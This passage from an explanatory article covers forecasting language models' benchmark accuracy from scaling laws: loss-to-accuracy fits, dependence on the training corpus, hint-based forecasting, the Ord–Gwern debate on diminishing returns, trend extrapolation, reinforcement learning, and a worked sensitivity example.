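At high loss, accuracy is 1 − g, roughly what guessing would achieve. As the loss falls past L₀, accuracy climbs toward 100%, and k sets how steeply it climbs. For MMLU, the collection of exam questions, g is 0.74, k is 4.83 and L₀ is 0.62. With the published constants, which are rounded, the predicted task loss for the 7-billion-parameter model is about 0.75 and the predicted accuracy is about 52%. The exact fit came within 0.6 points of the measured accuracy.

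The table gives the errors in percentage points, with the smaller target first. The last column uses the general loss on C4 web text instead of the task loss. The tasks other than MMLU and HellaSwag test everyday physics (PIQA), social situations, common sense and school science (OpenBookQA and both ARC sets).

| Task | Questions | Error using task loss | Error using C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6, 0.3 | 1.1, 2.6 |
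| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2, 2.1 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2, 1.7 | 3.7, 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1, 3.5 | 4.2, 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2, 3.7 | 1.0, 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4, 11.1 | 0.9, 2.5 |

The large errors on the ARC sets come mainly from the loss step, which predicted a task loss 7% to 16% too high. Noise is part of the reason, since tasks whose loss fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a small model tended to have larger errors. C4 loss worked much better on ARC, but Bhagia and colleagues still recommend task loss as the default because task loss did better on the two largest question sets and C4 may be a poor guide to tasks far from ordinary web text.

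The fitted exponents also differ by task, even though the models and training corpus are the same. Combining α_N and α_D in the usual way gives a compute exponent of 0.12 for MMLU, 0.11 for HellaSwag, 0.07 for CommonsenseQA and 0.26 for ARC-Easy. The last two are doubtful, since both fits mispredicted the target models' task loss by more than 10%. Even so, the exponent for a whole corpus may not apply to every kind of text a task involves.

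A ladder also has to be large enough. When the researchers cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The method worked only when a program scored each candidate answer separately. When the prompt listed all the answers and the model had to pick a letter, models with fewer than several billion parameters did no better than chance. To predict accuracy in that format, the researchers had to use checkpoints from the first quarter to half of the target models' own training.

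### The same fall in loss on different tasks

In the accuracy step, the same reduction in task loss produces very different gains across benchmarks. At the midpoint of each fitted curve, lowering the task loss by 0.05 bits per byte raises accuracy by about 11 points on HellaSwag, 4 on MMLU and 2 on CommonsenseQA. The gain on each benchmark is smaller far from the midpoint.

This comparison assumes that the task loss falls, but whether it does depends on the corpus. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained one series of models on a mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. They trained another on C4 alone, with 44 compute budgets from 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On the mixture, accuracy rose with compute on all 12 benchmarks, which included maths and programming. On C4,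 it rose on general questions, reaching more than 10 points above chance on eight benchmarks, but stayed at chance on maths and code. Someone who saw only the C4 loss curve could not tell that thousands of times more compute had failed to improve accuracy on those tasks.

The relationship between loss and downstream accuracy also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader corpus. The two groups fell on the same curve when they plotted HellaSwag accuracy against loss on C4, but when they used loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared far better, reaching a given accuracy at a higher loss. This is probably because C4 models are worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest. On CoQA, a test of conversational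 question answering, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which corpus looked better.

The relationship between loss and task performance is more stable when the corpus is fixed, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed, but there are exceptions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier result in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

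### Which tasks follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. They counted a task as predictable only if accuracy followed nearly a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This standard was strict enough that a sharp S-shaped curve, like those Bhagia and colleagues fitted, could count as a failure. A task's category also depended on the set-up. For example, CommonsenseQA scaled predictably in one study but erratically in another that offered fewer answer choices.

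Krajewski and colleagues got better results by leaving out the loss. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.2 and Q is 37%, then −log Q is about 1. Using 32 times the compute halves it and raises Q to 61%, and another 32 times raises Q to 78%. When the researchers predicted models beyond the fitted range, this formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They concluded that errors from the loss step grow in the accuracy step.

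Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion after trying to predict accuracy in one step. But they fitted a formula with seven constants to only 16 finished runs, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more budgets. Bhagia's predictions also required extrapolating further. Their targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, while the Apple forecasts reached at most 6.7 times the largest compute in the fit. So the direct formula has not been shown to work at the distances where forecasts are most useful.

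Neither method helps if all the small models score zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore made the benchmark easier in small steps. They showed the tested model part of a worked solution, showed it the solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence the tested model's choice of each token. On the original GSM8K problems, Delphi models stay near zero until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scores above 7%.

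Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a larger hint had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to both and use it to predict accuracy without a hint. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP and hints from a stronger model, they predicted the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. The method needs worked solutions or a capable teacher, so it suits known tasks better than abilities no model yet has. It also assumes that a given hint is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, which held better for some model families than for others.

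Other researchers try to use more of the information in each evaluation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy and the losses on individual tokens, on the grounds that averaging those losses hides useful information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) borrows a type of statistical model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each test-taker.

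### The dispute over diminishing returns

People have long disagreed about whether scaling is efficient, because it is unclear how loss relates to ability. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that scaling laws show extremely poor returns. With Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord noted that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He thought the Chinchilla results were even worse, because their curve flattens on logarithmic axes, where a power law would be straight.

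That flattening comes largely from the irreducible loss. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a million times. Ord's broader point still holds after this correction, since each further halving multiplies the required compute by another 49.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern had answered a similar worry two months earlier, in comments on *the importance of diminishing returns*, an Econlib article by the economist Scott Sumner. Gwern wrote that returns to scale had diminished from the start, that developers used the measured power laws to plan their models, and that the important questions were how fast returns diminish and what follows from that. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern proposed using "diminishing returns" only for results worse than the known laws predict.

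Gwern wrote earlier, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that the huge increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did not bring the diminishing returns many people expected. This is consistent with the later comments if it refers to abilities rather than loss. Models learn common patterns first, so the last improvements in loss may come from harder patterns. *larger language models may disappoint you* attributes an argument of this kind to Gwern and others, then disputes its conclusion.

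Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and the probability a model gives the right token in those places rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5 nats, but its average loss over all text falls by only 0.0045 nats. At Chinchilla's scale, about 18% more compute would produce the same fall in the average. A model could also lower its average loss by 0.0045 nats by getting slightly better at predicting the phrases people use to sign off forum posts, so we cannot tell from the average alone which improvement the model made.

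What a model gains from more compute depends on how often each pattern occurs in the corpus. The cleanest scaling laws relate parameters, tokens and compute to loss on held-out text from the same distribution as the training data. They describe how well a model learns that distribution, which may contain little of what the developer wants. When models were weak, learning web text better improved almost all their capabilities. Now, most of the remaining improvement on web text may have little to do with a capability such as original mathematics. Adding more mathematics to the corpus changes both the scaling law and the model's position on it.

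Ord and Gwern also disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Ord accepted that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that a company might therefore profit from enormous runs. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem that a thousand $100 queries might never solve. If the value of an ability jumps at some threshold, a slow and predictable fall in loss could have sudden consequences.

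### Forecasting from trends over time

Many forecasters extrapolate measures of ability instead of loss. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best model's score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

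These trends reflect everything developers changed from year to year, including the amount of compute, the architecture, the optimiser, the corpus and the training after pretraining. Forecasters usually sum up the changes other than compute as algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. Other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about sixfold to between 16- and 60-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, these rates imply that effective compute grows between 1,700-fold and 14-million-fold over three years.

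The estimates may differ partly because they count different things as algorithmic improvements. Adding maths problems to the corpus has little effect on an estimate based on loss for a fixed test text, but a large effect on one based on maths benchmarks, where the new data counts as an improvement in method. A single yearly factor is also misleading if some gains, such as those from the move from LSTMs to transformers, are much larger at large scale.

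The choice matters most when the forecaster expects compute to grow at a different rate than it has so far. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year, while compute has grown fourfold a year. Suppose also that the horizon scales as a power of effective compute, and that compute now grows only twofold a year while efficiency improves at the same rate as before.

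| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Past growth in effective compute | Forecast growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times a year | 2.8 times a year |
| 3 times | 12 times | 4.5 times |
| 6 times | 24 times | 5.1 times |
| 16 times | 64 times | 5.7 times |
| 60 times | 240 times | 6.1 times |

All five rows fit the past equally well. If compute and efficiency always grow together, we cannot tell from the trend alone how much each contributed. All the forecasts could also be too high, because researchers need compute to find better methods, so slower growth in compute could slow gains in efficiency.

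*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that post-training on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable while confounding it with the effects of time. A newer model may score higher than an older one with the same pretraining compute because its developers trained it on questions similar to the benchmark's. The gain on that benchmark is real but may not extend to other tasks.

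### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to assume that the corpus is fixed. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks. Its successful attempts are then made more likely. The model learns from text it wrote itself, so the data change as it improves.

What a model can learn from a problem depends on how often it already succeeds. In a common design, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between the good and bad ones. If all of them succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both a success and a failure is

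1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

The chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is 1.6% for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, 81% for one it solves a tenth of the time, nearly 100% for one it solves half the time, and 15% for one it solves 99% of the time. Each problem is therefore most useful for a limited period, and the useful problems get harder as the model improves.

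A scaling curve measured on one set of problems may flatten because the model has mastered most of them. Adding harder problems could make it rise again. The spread of difficulty in the problem set then plays a role like that of the Zipf distribution in theories of pretraining, except that developers can choose it. The pretraining corpus still determines where reinforcement learning starts. In the Apple experiments, a model trained only on C4 performed at chance on code. Such a model would rarely produce a working program for reinforcement learning to reward.

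No formula for this stage is as widely accepted as the Chinchilla law is for pretraining. In a chart OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Another chart shows the same pattern for the compute used to answer. Ord takes this as a sign that steady gains require exponentially growing resources. But the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks straight on such a chart, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. How quickly a score rises also depends on how the difficulty of the test problems is distributed, so the slope on AIME is a poor guide to the slope on other tasks.

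Van Adrichem and colleagues included post-trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families and could often forecast the larger ones from the smaller. They compared models by parameter count and assumed that developers had trained every model in a family the same way. Their results therefore support forecasts across sizes within a family, but do not show what more reinforcement learning would add. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only pretrained models and warned that later training can change accuracy.

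### A worked forecast

A simple example compares the uncertainties in a forecast made from pretraining alone. Suppose a developer has a model with a task loss of 0.75 bits per byte and an accuracy of 52%, about what the fitted curves give for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU. The floor on the task loss is 0.45. The developer plans to use a thousand times as much compute, along with better data that have the same effect as tripling the compute again.

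With a compute exponent of 0.15, the reducible loss falls from 0.30 to 0.30 × 3,000^(−0.15), or about 0.09, so the task loss is 0.54. A curve as steep as MMLU's (k = 4.8) converts this loss to an accuracy of 70%. The table changes one assumption at a time. Every curve in the last row passes through the developer's current accuracy of 52%.

| Assumption | Low, central and high forecast assumptions | Accuracy |
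|---|---|---|
| Compute exponent | 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 | 68%, 70%, 72% |
| Data multiplier | 1, 3, 10 | 69%, 70%, 71% |
| Floor on task loss | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 64%, 70%, 76% |
| Steepness of the task curve, k | 2.2, 4.8, 12.7 | 60%, 70%, 91% |

The forecast is most sensitive to the steepness. Varying it from 2.2 to 12.7, a range that covers the curves for CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, changes the forecast by 31 points. Varying the exponent from 0.12, which is close to the fitted value for MMLU, to 0.18, the refitted value for Chinchilla, changes the forecast by only about four points. Varying the data multiplier changes it by less than three.

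Data can matter more than a multiplier indicates, because a multiplier captures only one of their effects. With the central curve, no multiplier could raise the forecast above 77%, the accuracy at the loss floor. A different corpus can lower that floor for the task or change the curve that converts loss to accuracy. It can also leave the task out, and then accuracy might stay at chance, as it did for code in the models trained on C4.

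The 31-point range applies to a forecaster who has not measured the curve for the task. A ladder narrows it considerably. In Bhagia and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy step on its own had an average relative error of about 3.6%, while the loss step had errors of 5.2% and 6.6% for the two target models. Once the curve is known, the loss forecast can be the larger source of error. But their ladder used the same data mix as the target models, and a developer who changes the mix may have to measure the curves again.
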